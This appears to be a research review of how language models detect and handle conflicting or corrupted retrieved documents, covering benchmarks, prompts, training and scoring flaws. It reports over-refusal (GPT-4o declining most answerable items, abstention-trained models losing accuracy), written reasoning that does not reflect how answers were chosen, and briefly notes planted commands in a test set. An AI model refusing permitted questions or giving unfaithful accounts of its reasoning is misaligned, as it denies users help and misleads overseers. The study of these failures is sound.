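Good presentation might make a model too trusting. In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models pairs of conflicting web pages and swapped features such as appearance between them. A page's appearance strongly affected the answers of Claude 3, which could see the pages as images. Most retrieval systems give models only text, so this finding applies mainly to those that supply images of pages.

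In plain text, the signals that impress people seem to matter less. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) studied which of two conflicting web texts a model follows. References and a confident tone had no effect or a slightly negative one. Relevance mattered far more, and adding a prefix stating that the text was about the question made models follow it substantially more often. Models might also follow a badly formatted page less often if the damage hides its relevance.

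Newer results are mixed. In the simulated searches by Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, a sensational style made GPT-5-mini less accurate but hardly affected two small search models. Doulcet and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 compare pairs of transcriptions with the original page. When both contained errors, it preferred the one with the more serious error 29 percent of the time, and it often preferred one of two transcriptions that differed only in harmless ways. So a recent small model sometimes mistook differences in form for differences in meaning, even when it could see the original.

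None of these studies varies formatting and truth independently, which would take four versions of each document: true and tidy, true and garbled, false and tidy, and false and garbled. With invented numbers, suppose a model follows 90 percent of the true documents and 50 percent of the false ones when they are tidy, but 80 and 33 percent when they are garbled. The model is more reluctant to use garbled documents, as its criterion moves from −0.64 to −0.20, but it is no better at telling which are true, as its d′ is about 1.28 in both cases. Because it rejects more false claims in garbled documents, this reluctance might be mistaken for better judgement.

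## Noticing a defect and acting on it

A model can correctly report that retrieved documents conflict and still give dangerous advice. Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's AI assistant about a fever syrup for a small child, and the search returns two leaflets, one with a dose of 5 ml and one with a misprinted dose of 50 ml. When the parent asks whether the leaflets agree, the model replies, "No, they give different doses, so one of them may be wrong." But when the parent then asks how much to give, the model answers with the misprinted dose, 50 ml.

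Handling the misprint involves four steps, and a model can fail at any of them:

| Step | In the syrup example | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the conflict | The model's internal numbers differ according to whether the leaflets agree | Train a simple classifier on those numbers |
| Acknowledging it | The model writes that the doses differ | Look for a statement of the conflict in the answer |
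| Choosing a source | The model relies on one leaflet, or on what it learned in training | Compare the answer with each source |
| Answering safely | The model recommends 5 ml, or tells the parent to ask a pharmacist | Have a person or another model rate the advice |

A model can also skip steps. If it learned the right dose in training, it might answer 5 ml without mentioning the misprint. If it can't identify which leaflet is right, it can answer safely by recommending neither dose. A model that chooses the right leaflet can still give unsafe advice by leaving out the limit of four doses a day.

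### Conflicts inside the model

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, looked in models' activations for signs that the retrieved documents conflicted. They took 2,391 questions and replaced names in the documents so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with three sets of five documents. One set contained the answer, one did not, and one contained two versions of the same document with different answers. For each of 16 open models, with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier to tell the three kinds of set apart, using only the activations in one layer just before the model began to answer.

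The classifiers were right 69 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would be right a third of the time. When prompted to answer, decline or report a conflict, most of the models themselves did little better than guessing. With Qwen3.5-27B, for example, the classifier reached 91 percent and the best prompt 50 percent.

The real gap between noticing a defect and acting on it is probably smaller. Most models could write only 64 tokens, and the scoring program searched their answers for set phrases, so a model that described the conflict at length or in other words could fail. The one model allowed 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-20b, matched its classifier's 82 percent with its best prompt. Qwen3-4B, which is much smaller than Qwen3.5-27B, reached 80 percent with two of the prompts.

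The classifiers may also have identified the conflicting sets by recognising near-copies rather than the contradiction, since only those sets contained two near-copies of one document. Adding a fourth set, with two near-copies that agree, would rule this out.

Even if a model represents the conflict, it may not use that information. When Huq and colleagues copied the model's activations from one situation into another, the classifier's output usually changed, but the model's written answer changed only partly.

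Detecting a conflict also doesn't settle which source to trust. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a similar classifier for recognising retrieved statements that contradict the model's training. The system then marks these statements in the prompt so that the model gives them more weight. This would help if the retrieved text gave a new stamp price, but could do harm if it contained a misprinted dose.

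### Acknowledging a conflict and giving dangerous advice

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested models in conversations with four questions. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. The user then says that some sources call high doses safe while others warn of kidney damage, asks which are right, and finally asks what dose to take. Each question triggers a search for five documents, and earlier documents stay in the prompt. The researchers added false reassurances to 30 percent of the documents and varied when the search could return the altered documents.

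There were six such conversations, on subjects such as health, finance and software security, and each model went through 216 runs. To measure acknowledgement, a program searched the third answer for words such as "however" and "conflicting". A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, judged whether the final advice was dangerous. People also labelled 50 conversations per model. The table gives percentages:

| Model | Acknowledged the conflict (keywords) | Dangerous final advice (automated judge) | Acknowledged the conflict (people) | Dangerous final advice (people) |
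|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 55 | 22 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 67 | 28 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 39 | 14 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 8 | 6 |

By the automated measures, Qwen2.5-7B both acknowledged conflicts and gave dangerous advice most often, while Mistral-7B did both least often. Yu and colleagues conclude that recognising a contradiction does not lead models to resolve it safely.

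Both automated measures are poor. The word "however" alone accounted for 41 to 68 percent of the acknowledgements. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's acknowledgement rate falls to 21 percent, just below the 1.5B model's 22 percent. Also, the user had already pointed out the conflict, so a model could acknowledge it by repeating the question.

The judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of 194 answers, it rated 41 percent as dangerous, while people rated about 15 percent as dangerous. Its main mistake was to rate safe discussions of a risk as dangerous. This mistake alone could make models that acknowledge more conflicts look more dangerous, because their answers contain more of these discussions.

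The human labels avoid that problem, and by those labels the 1.5B model is the most dangerous of the four. They also allow a more direct comparison, within each model, between conversations where the model acknowledged the conflict and those where it did not. The rate of dangerous advice differed by at most 2.2 points. That would mean acknowledgement made no difference, but some of these figures can't be right. Mistral acknowledged the conflict in 8 percent of 50 conversations, which is four. The paper reports that 6.3 percent of those four ended in dangerous advice, which would be a quarter of a conversation.

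#### Model size and accumulated evidence

The researchers also ran larger Qwen2.5 models and concluded that the problem grows with size. According to the automated judges, dangerous advice rose from 55 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 67 percent at 7 billion, 87 percent at 14 billion and 94 percent at 32 billion. Human reviewers put the rates for the same models at 18, 15, 22 and 24 percent. The largest model was rated by a different automated judge, which was even more prone to false alarms. The human results are again inconsistent, because 24 percent of the 25 answers sampled from the 32-billion model is only 6, but the human count includes 10 dangerous answers from conversations where that model acknowledged the conflict.

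It is also unclear how much the accumulated documents mattered. The judge rated at most 15 percent of answers as dangerous in single-question tests, and 53 to 94 percent at the third question of a conversation. But the questions differed, and some were leading. Removing the earlier documents while keeping the conversation lowered the rate at the third question by only 2 to 6 points in the three models tested.

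Telling Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicts roughly halved its rate of dangerous advice, from 67 to 35 percent according to the judge and from 15 to 8 percent according to people. The same instruction made Llama-3-8B acknowledge conflicts far more often, but its advice became slightly more dangerous by both measures. People rated 25 answers per condition, so each change in their ratings amounts to fewer than two answers.

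A different instruction, to identify the contradictions first, seemed to triple Mistral's rate of dangerous advice, but the increase disappeared when people rated the answers. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's rate from at most 0.5 percent to 7.4 percent, and nobody has checked that increase by hand.

The open models in this study are small and date from 2023 and 2024. They could write only 120 tokens per answer, which may have cut off some warnings. Newer models may behave differently. The newer models that Luo and colleagues tested kept correct answers more often when they mentioned the conflict. The prompts in that study did not point out the conflict first, so mentioning it was better evidence that the model had detected it.

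### Comparing the two answers step by step

A prompt can also make a model compare the document with its own knowledge before it chooses between them. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call their version context-driven decomposition. It tells the model to:

1. extract the answer that the text implies;
2. state the answer from its own knowledge;
3. compare the two;
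4. if they conflict, find the claims responsible and check them against established history or science;
5. resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

Suppose a model is asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and it retrieves a page stating that it does. This contradicts what the model learned in training, so the model has to examine the claim before answering.

The researchers took 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the alterations and was also the main model tested. The table gives its accuracy with altered passages, in percent:

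| Prompt | Swapped name | Logical contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Instruction to check for conflict | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

The simple instruction to use the passage unless it conflicted with well-established knowledge gained 10.5 points over ordinary RAG, while decomposition gained 15.1. Decomposition improved on the instruction most when one claim was wrong and the model could identify it. Without the step that isolates and checks conflicting claims, decomposition's average fell to 65.1 percent.

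The full procedure also made the model worse at using good evidence. With the original passages, accuracy fell from 84.9 percent under ordinary RAG to 67.2 percent under decomposition. At these rates, decomposition would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54 percent of the passages were defective, which would be unusually high. Chen and colleagues don't report how the simpler instruction affected answers from the original passages, so it might reduce accuracy there by less or by a similar amount.

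Ideally, a system would use decomposition only when there is a conflict. The researchers tested this by having Gemini score how strongly each passage contradicted the model's own answer, then using decomposition for the 30 percent with high scores. Accuracy on altered passages was 68.5 percent. Choosing 30 percent at random would have given about 67.5 percent, so the score barely helped find the passages that needed decomposition.

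Strangely, decomposition did better with altered passages than with the originals. The altered passages evidently still contained useful clues, because even ordinary RAG did better with them than the model did with no passage. The scoring program may also have given credit to hedged answers. But neither explains why accurate passages led to lower scores, and until this is explained, the size of decomposition's benefit is uncertain.

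#### Altering the written reasoning

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the written steps determined the answer. They inserted into the reasoning a statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1 to 28.0 percent, a relative drop of 64.1 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the relative change ranged from a 7 percent drop to a 3 percent rise, yet decomposition had helped all three by 2.2 to 4.6 points.

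The inserted text was also an instruction, which may explain the difference. Gemini may have followed the instruction to trust the context, whether or not it treated the statement that there was no conflict as true. Inserting only a false statement would separate the effect of the statement from that of the instruction, but the researchers left that test for later.

The Claude models may also have ignored or corrected the insertion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the experimenters change the 3 in the model's working to 7. A model may still answer 8, point out the mistake, or carry it forward and answer 12. The study found that task difficulty affects how much a model depends on its written steps. Chen and colleagues' questions were probably easier for the Claude models than for Gemini, since with altered passages under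 ordinary RAG the Claude models answered 76 to 79 percent correctly and Gemini 63 percent, so the Claude models may have needed the written steps less.

A third possibility is that the Claude models had settled on their answers before they finished writing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with signs of an answer forming inside nine models. The two matched at only 61.9 percent of steps. In most of the mismatches, the answer was already settled, but the model kept writing as if it were not. Changing such text would have little effect on the answer.

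The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a small effect doesn't mean that a model did no reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on worked solutions to the wrong problems still solved 82 percent of familiar problems, although they never wrote out a valid solution. Some of the useful computation may therefore happen outside the written steps. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three other models, all open, and found that the written reasoning influenced their answers, though the models didn't report that influence. So a model's explanation of how it resolved a conflict between documents may not describe how it chose its answer.

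### Declining to answer

If the two syrup leaflets look equally reliable and the model doesn't know the dose, declining to give one is the best answer.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain at the right times. It started with 100 questions that leading models could answer from a single passage and another 100 that came with ten passages each. Language models then edited the questions or passages in 176 ways to create six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false assumption in the question, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Only some of these are defects in the documents themselves.

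Each defect had a mild, a moderate and a severe version. The model should still answer when the defect is mild, but otherwise it should decline and give the right reason. Four language models had to approve every edit, which left 1,600 items with one passage and 1,506 with ten. In a sample, a human expert accepted 93.1 percent of the single-passage items and 88.3 percent of the ten-passage items.

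The best model on single passages, Claude Sonnet 4, declined for the right reason on 73.0 percent of the items it should have declined. With ten passages, its score fell to 36.1 percent, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, managed only 47.4 percent. The table shows how models responded on average to three of the defects when they should have declined, in percent:

| Defect | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: declined for the right reason | Ten passages: answered anyway | Ten passages: declined for the right reason |
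|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3 | 82.7 | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| Missing information | 11.5 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| Ambiguity | 50.1 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

Models usually noticed a contradiction when given a single passage, but they missed or disregarded it almost half the time when given ten, which is closer to a real search. Some of their answers may have been reasonable, though, because another passage could resolve the contradiction, and the expert rejected about one in eight of the sampled ten-passage items.

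#### The cost of declining too often

On RefusalBench, GPT-4o declined all but 4.3 percent of the single-passage items it should have declined, but also more than 60 percent of those it should have answered. Its d′ was at most about 1.5 and its criterion was about 1.0 or higher, so it was very reluctant to answer. In ClashEval, its criterion was −0.79. Only RefusalBench gave models a list of reasons for declining. The two tests are very different, but a reversal this large suggests that the prompt matters a great deal.

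Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones, with a correlation of −0.78 on single passages. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 reasoning tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

However, each question that models should have answered contained a mild defect, so the 60 percent figure measures GPT-4o's caution about slightly flawed evidence, not how often it would decline with sound evidence. The leading models had answered all the original single-passage questions correctly. Some of the caution may have been justified. One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The accepted answer is 1611, because the passage says the company "gained a foothold" that year, but a reader could object that a foothold isn't control.

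In other tests, models also differ widely in how often they decline questions they have enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), the large open model Qwen3-235B declined 12 percent of such questions, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to decline more.

These tests usually classify each response as either an answer or a refusal, but some responses are both. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts these in a separate category. For example, a model might write that it can't determine the syrup dose because the leaflets conflict, then add that 50 ml is typical. A grader that looks only for a refusal would pass this response, although it is no safer than the answer at the start of this section.

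### Training models to be selective

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to use only the good parts of its search results. Their test and training set, SelectBench, mixes sentences that support the right answer with wrong summaries, outdated claims, bad advice and other misleading text. Most items also contain planted commands, which belong to the separate problem of deliberate attacks.

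The researchers first ran a pilot on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 100 examples each of unsafe, outdated and badly formatted content. Both models used the good evidence and left out the bad in every outdated or badly formatted example. With unsafe content, the 4B model did this in only 30 percent of examples and the 9B model in 20 percent, mostly because they rejected all the evidence. Other studies found errors with outdated documents, so the examples with perfect scores were probably easy.

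They then trained the 4B model by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The basic reward was:

- −1 if the model adopted forbidden content or failed to search;
- +1 if it searched and gave a correct, complete answer without adopting forbidden content;
- 0 otherwise, for example if it gave some other wrong answer or declined needlessly.

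Long answers lost part of their reward. In one version of the training, a program assigned the rewards by matching phrases. In the other, a DeepSeek model judged the answers. The table shows the results on 325 new questions, which the researchers scored by matching phrases:

| Model | Correct and complete | Adopted forbidden content | Correct, with nothing forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 276 | 236 | 73 (22.5%) |
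| Trained with phrase matching | 276 | 225 | 83 (25.5%) |
| Trained with the DeepSeek judge | 282 | 224 | 86 (26.5%) |

With the judge, 21 questions went from failure to success and 8 did the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers made nine such comparisons, and none of the gains was statistically significant after they corrected for that.

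The low success rates partly reflect the scoring program, which searched both the model's reasoning and its answer for forbidden phrases. It made exceptions for phrases close to a word such as "not" or "false", but a sentence like "One result names Lyon, and the official record contradicts it" could still count as adopting Lyon. Of the original model's 276 correct answers, 203 failed because of a forbidden phrase, and some of these may have mentioned a false claim only to reject it. The phrase-matching reward had the same flaw, so it could train a model to stop mentioning conflicts that users need to know about.

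Training with the judge did no measurable harm on clean questions. On 7,080 questions from HotpotQA with their ordinary documents, the model gave exactly the right answer 60.03 percent of the time both before and after training. However, the training changed the model's behaviour so little that a large loss would have been surprising, and stronger training might produce larger losses as well as larger gains.

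#### Balancing two kinds of conflict

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, obtained larger gains by changing how much of the training went to each kind of conflict. Some of their questions came with documents that contradicted each other, and others with documents that contradicted the model's memory. If the model's attempts at a question are all wrong or all right, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The kind of conflict that produces both right and wrong attempts can therefore dominate the training.

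ReCon measures how much each kind is contributing and gives extra attempts to the one that lags behind. It starts these attempts partway through a failed answer, at a point where the model became much less certain about what to write next. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on ConflictBank, a set of questions with conflicting documents. The measure is F1, which reflects how many words the model's answer shares with the right one:

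| Training | Documents conflict with each other | Documents conflict with memory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed | 78.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| Document conflicts first, then memory | 70.8 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Memory conflicts first, then documents | 79.7 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

Training on one kind of conflict and then the other left the model weaker on the first. Extra attempts that ignored the kind of conflict helped with contradictory documents (82.3) but not with conflicts with the model's memory (74.2), so targeting the attempts by kind seems to matter. ReCon also raised the overall score on RAMDocs, a set the model had not trained on, from 53.3 to 58.7. But all the test sets contained conflicts, so these results don't show whether the model became worse at using documents that agree.

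#### Training models to abstain

Training a model to abstain can make it cautious without making it much more selective. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a pair of models fine-tuned to abstain when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. On answerable questions, the 3-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 22.7 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the model it was based on. The 7-billion version had an accuracy of 24.5 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for its original model.

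A selective model would mostly decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The smaller Trust-Align model declined 395 answerable questions, but its base model had answered 43.2 percent of these correctly, not much below the 49.1 percent it got right across all answerable questions. However, the test puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage by also accepting answers from memory, which Trust-Align had learned not to give.

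## What these tests can and cannot show

A model that repeats a false claim from a document has failed to recognize bad evidence only if a careful reader with the same information could have known not to trust the claim. Researchers usually conclude that the model failed when it repeats a false claim, but for some defects even a careful reader could not have known.

### Errors that no reader can detect

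Suppose a postal price list gives the cost of a registered letter to Norway as 7.40 euros because a clerk misread 7.20. The model never learned this price in training, the list is consistent, and no other passage mentions registered letters.

Now suppose the price really is 7.40 and the clerk copied it correctly. The model receives the same prompt, so it has no basis for responding differently. If it answers 7.40, it accepts an error in the first case, and if it declines, it fails to use correct evidence in the second. A more capable model would face the same problem, and so would a human expert who had only the prompt. Yadav makes the same kind of argument about facts that change back.

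Accepting a false document is evidence of poor discernment only if something could have revealed that it was false, such as the model's own knowledge, another passage or a clue on the page. Many testers rely on the model's knowledge. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), for example, attributes an error to the retrieved text only if the model had answered the question correctly without it.

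This check works only if the model gives its own answer before it sees the document, because a persuasive document could change the belief that the model is supposed to compare it with. In their decomposition prompt, Chen and colleagues ask for that answer with the text already in view, and they acknowledge that the result is not context-free.

Even a correct prior answer does not prove that the model should have kept it, because a model that gets 80 percent of such questions right cannot identify which ones.

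### When following the document is reasonable

Let p be the probability that the model's prior answer is right and r the probability that the document is right. Assume that their errors are independent. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 questions if p is 0.8, first in a mostly sound collection and then in a test with half its documents corrupted:

| | r = 0.95 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 400 |
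| Only the document right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the prior answer right | 40 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |

Suppose the two sources disagree, and that each source's errors are spread evenly over m wrong options. The probability that the document is right and the prior answer is the particular wrong option the model gave is r(1 − p)/m. The probability of the reverse is p(1 − r)/m. The m cancels, so the odds in favour of the document are

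(1 − p) r : p (1 − r)

The odds favor the document whenever r is greater than p. They are 0.19 to 0.04, or 4.75 to 1, in its favor when r is 0.95, but 0.10 to 0.40, or 4 to 1 against it, when r is 0.5.

That threshold holds whether or not the errors are independent. If b is the probability that both sources are right, then the document alone is right with probability r − b, and the prior answer alone is right with probability p − b. The first is larger exactly when r exceeds p, whatever b is, so dependence changes only the size of the odds.

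A model that always follows the document would be right 95 percent of the time in the mostly sound collection, while one that always ignores it would be right 80 percent of the time. In the half-corrupted test, the first model would score 50 percent and the second still 80. So a policy that works well for users can score poorly in a test. ClashEval's context bias would be 100 percent for the first model in both settings, because the measure covers only the cases where the document was wrong and the prior answer right, which are 40 questions in 1,000 in the mostly sound collection.

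Ordinary collections can be good enough that relying on retrieved passages is worthwhile. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares commercial products on 1,000 questions and reports that retrieval cut wrong answers from about 56 percent to 2 or 3 percent. Stress tests contain far more defects than ordinary collections. For example, most of the passages that Yang and colleagues retrieved from RAGStress's mixed store were corrupted.

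#### Fixed rules and changing collections

Pham Van and Tran (2026) based an experiment on this reasoning in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They gave models questions with facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each set of facts had a correct version and a version in which a false fact replaced the one that gave the answer. The score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counted as zero.

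If a method treats every collection alike, its score in a collection with a share f of sound documents is

S(f) = f × S(sound) + (1 − f) × S(false)

A method's expected score, plotted against the share of sound documents, is a straight line between its score with only false documents and its score with only sound ones. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. If 68 and −65 are typical scores for the first group, Astute RAG does better only when fewer than about two thirds of the documents are sound.

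Pham Van and Tran then built a system that takes the share of sound documents as a setting. It beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points on mixtures where few of the facts were correct, but the advantage disappeared when nearly all of them were. The researchers gave the system the true share each time, whereas an operator would have to estimate it.

They also ran it on ClashEval, where 89 percent of the records they used had an altered document. With Llama 3.1 8B, GenRead, which answers from the model's memory, did best. It scored −9.5, compared with −29.1 for their own system, partly because it abstained on 62 percent of the questions. On the unaltered documents, GenRead was 53.9 points behind. The overall ranking therefore depended heavily on the share of altered documents.

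If a test reports separate results for sound and false documents, an operator who knows roughly how many documents in a collection are defective can estimate the score for that collection. The estimate assumes that the defects resemble those in the test.

### Clues and costs

The calculation so far treats all documents as equally reliable, but a defender of these tests could reply that the text often contains clues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inconsistency such as a dose that does not match the number of tablets appears in 40 percent of false documents and 1 percent of sound ones. Finding such an inconsistency divides the odds that the document is sound by 40, from 4.75 to 1 in favour to about 8 to 1 against. A model that ignores the clue has failed to discern bad evidence, even if 95 percent of the collection is sound.

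The best evidence of failure therefore comes from documents with clear clues, such as the simulated page that described Debussy as a 17th-century composer. Missing a subtle error is weaker evidence. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model searched documents for planted defects and found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, but only 6 of 12 plausible statements whose meaning the testers had reversed. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. The absurd insertions were also repetitive, since 37 of the 60 in the full set used the phrase "dolphin choir".

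The size of a disagreement between a model and a document is a poor clue to which one is wrong. AdaCAD, a method for combining a model's knowledge with a document, gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's next-word prediction. Pham Van and Tran measured this change when the supplied facts were false. The average was nearly the same whether Llama's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

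As a result, AdaCAD did badly on 267 questions that Llama could already answer correctly but for which the supplied facts were false. Llama gave a wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9 percent with an ordinary prompt, which more often led it to abstain. When the facts were right, however, AdaCAD had the best score of any method.

The cost of a mistake can also change what a model should do. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* uses the score

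Q = Pr( correct ) − 4 Pr( wrong )

In the mostly sound collection above, if two wrong answers almost never coincide, the sources disagree on 240 of 1,000 questions, and the document is right on 190 of those, or 79.2 percent. Following the document on these questions gives an average Q of 0.792 − 4 × 0.208, or about −0.04, which is slightly worse than the zero from abstaining. If each wrong answer deducted only one point instead of four, the average would be 0.58.

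An error in one direction can also do more harm than an error in the other. Suppose a document gives a higher dose than the model remembers, and wrongly giving the higher dose would do ten times as much harm as wrongly giving the lower one. Odds of 4.75 to 1 in the document's favor would then be too low to justify the higher dose, and it would usually be best to ask a pharmacist. A model that rejects the document's dose here may be making a good decision without having detected any error.

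### Misleading text from real discussions

Controlled corruptions show what caused a change in the answer, but they may not resemble the defects people ordinarily introduce. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead took its documents from Reddit discussions. Its test, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents that a search found for them.

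GPT-4 read each document and decided from it alone whether the claim was true. The researchers labelled the document supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's, misleading if it didn't, and unrelated if GPT-4 found no evidence either way. They labelled 16.4 percent of the documents supporting, 11.1 percent misleading and 72.5 percent unrelated.

Eight models then judged the claims. The table shows the percentage that five of them got right:

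| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Best search result | 64.8 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Five best search results | 65.9 | 68.6 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| Documents found for the claim | 53.2 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 61.1 |
| Misleading documents only | 46.0 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 33.4 | 36.8 |

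All eight models did worse with documents than without them, though the loss was sometimes under one point with ordinary search. The prompt included a warning that the context was not always relevant or correct, so the models were not just following an instruction to rely on it, as they may have been in some of the tests of outdated advice.

The bottom row needs more caution because the researchers chose its "misleading" documents for having misled GPT-4, a failure very like the one they then measured. The selection reflects more than quirks of GPT-4, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels (a kappa of 0.789) and the documents hurt GPT-4o less than they hurt most of the other models. But the row shows how models handle documents that tend to mislead models, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary Reddit thread would mislead them.

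The fourth row is harder to explain by misinformation. Claude was right 74.5 percent of the time with no documents and 36.0 percent with misleading ones. If only the misleading documents, 11.1 percent of the total, had affected it, its accuracy would have been about 70 percent. If it saw all of a claim's documents together, the 29.8 percent of claims with at least one misleading document would have lowered its accuracy to about 63 percent. It scored 52.6 percent, so much of the loss must come from documents not labeled as misleading. Irrelevant text evidently interfered too, as it did with Llama 2 in the study by Dai and colleagues.

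#### The comparison with people

Zeng and colleagues also asked four people to judge 64 claims, first without a document and then with one. Two were experts in neighbouring fields, and their accuracy was high and changed little. The other two, who knew little about politics, did better with the documents, while the models did worse.

This supports the premise that a careful reader could have known better. So do some of the published mistakes, which a reader could spot without specialist knowledge. In one, a model used the complaint "Is it normal to be taxed this much?" as evidence of a tax rise. In another, a model used a document about a cost of 300 million dollars to support a claim about 300 billion.

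Four people and 64 claims are too few for a firm estimate of the gap. The instructions told the participants that a document might be supporting, misleading or irrelevant, and that few were irrelevant. The participants also gave their second verdict after committing to a first, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. The models judged each version separately.

#### Conflicts on the web

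Pham Van and Tran cite a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that 57 percent of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. These contradictions give a reader something to check, so undetectable errors may be less common in a web search than in a test that supplies a single document. A contradiction need not involve a false statement, however, since the two paragraphs may describe different dates.

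Real defects may be easier for models to handle than invented ones in other ways too. In the health tests by Amirshahi and colleagues, real harmful pages did far less damage than documents written from scratch to mislead. RAGuard's misleading documents rarely state anything outright false, whereas the corrupted documents in ClashEval and RAGStress usually do. A rate measured on one kind of test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on the other.

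### What the scoring program counts

A scoring error can look like a failure to discern. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested whether models correct a wrong answer given earlier in a conversation. In a side experiment with a small model, the scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct when the conversation contained no wrong answer and 0 of 400 when it did, an apparent drop of 38.5 percentage points.

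All 800 answers were in fact correct. The prompt had asked the model to cite its source, but the program treated the citation marker as part of the answer, so answers with a marker did not match the reference. The model added the marker more often when the conversation contained a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the markers and reran the same program.

They found smaller problems elsewhere. In one set of 12 supposed errors, six were correct numbers with a unit or description, such as "115 students", where the scoring program accepted only the number. The program also rejected answer lines in bold type. Text matching did not always distort the results, though. When users insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy of the open model Nemotron fell by 32.9 points when a language model judged the answers and by 30.8 points when a program matched their text.

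Answers that mention a false claim in order to reject it cause a related problem, as they did in SelectBench. Pham Van and Tran reduced this problem by passing every long answer through a program that extracted the final answer without access to the correct one. This works for short factual answers, but it discards any warning that the sources disagree. When the answer is a paragraph of advice, a language-model grader can still miss a dangerous dose.

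#### Abstentions and their causes

Counting abstentions as errors can misrepresent what went wrong. Pagadala and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-120b passages that contained the right answer. When a user then insisted on a wrong answer and asked for confirmation, the model lost 67 answers it had previously got right. It abstained in 34 of those cases and agreed with the user in only 19. From accuracy alone, a reader might have assumed that the model mostly agreed with the user.

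RAGuard's prompt required models to answer true or false, and any other reply counted as wrong. A model that correctly recognised weak evidence therefore got no credit for abstaining.

An abstention may come from another part of the system rather than the model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced evidence through a fact-checking system step by step. On claims that the evidence could settle, the system wrongly returned "not enough information" 34 times. In 33 of those cases, the model had received all the necessary evidence. It abstained in 15 of them and reached a verdict in the other 18, but automatic checks later replaced those verdicts with "not enough information".

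One claim stated that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them, and the model's written reasoning correctly rejected the claim, but the model then entered "supported" in the verdict field. The checks found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". An outside observer would see an abstention and might blame the search or the model's understanding of the evidence, although both had worked.

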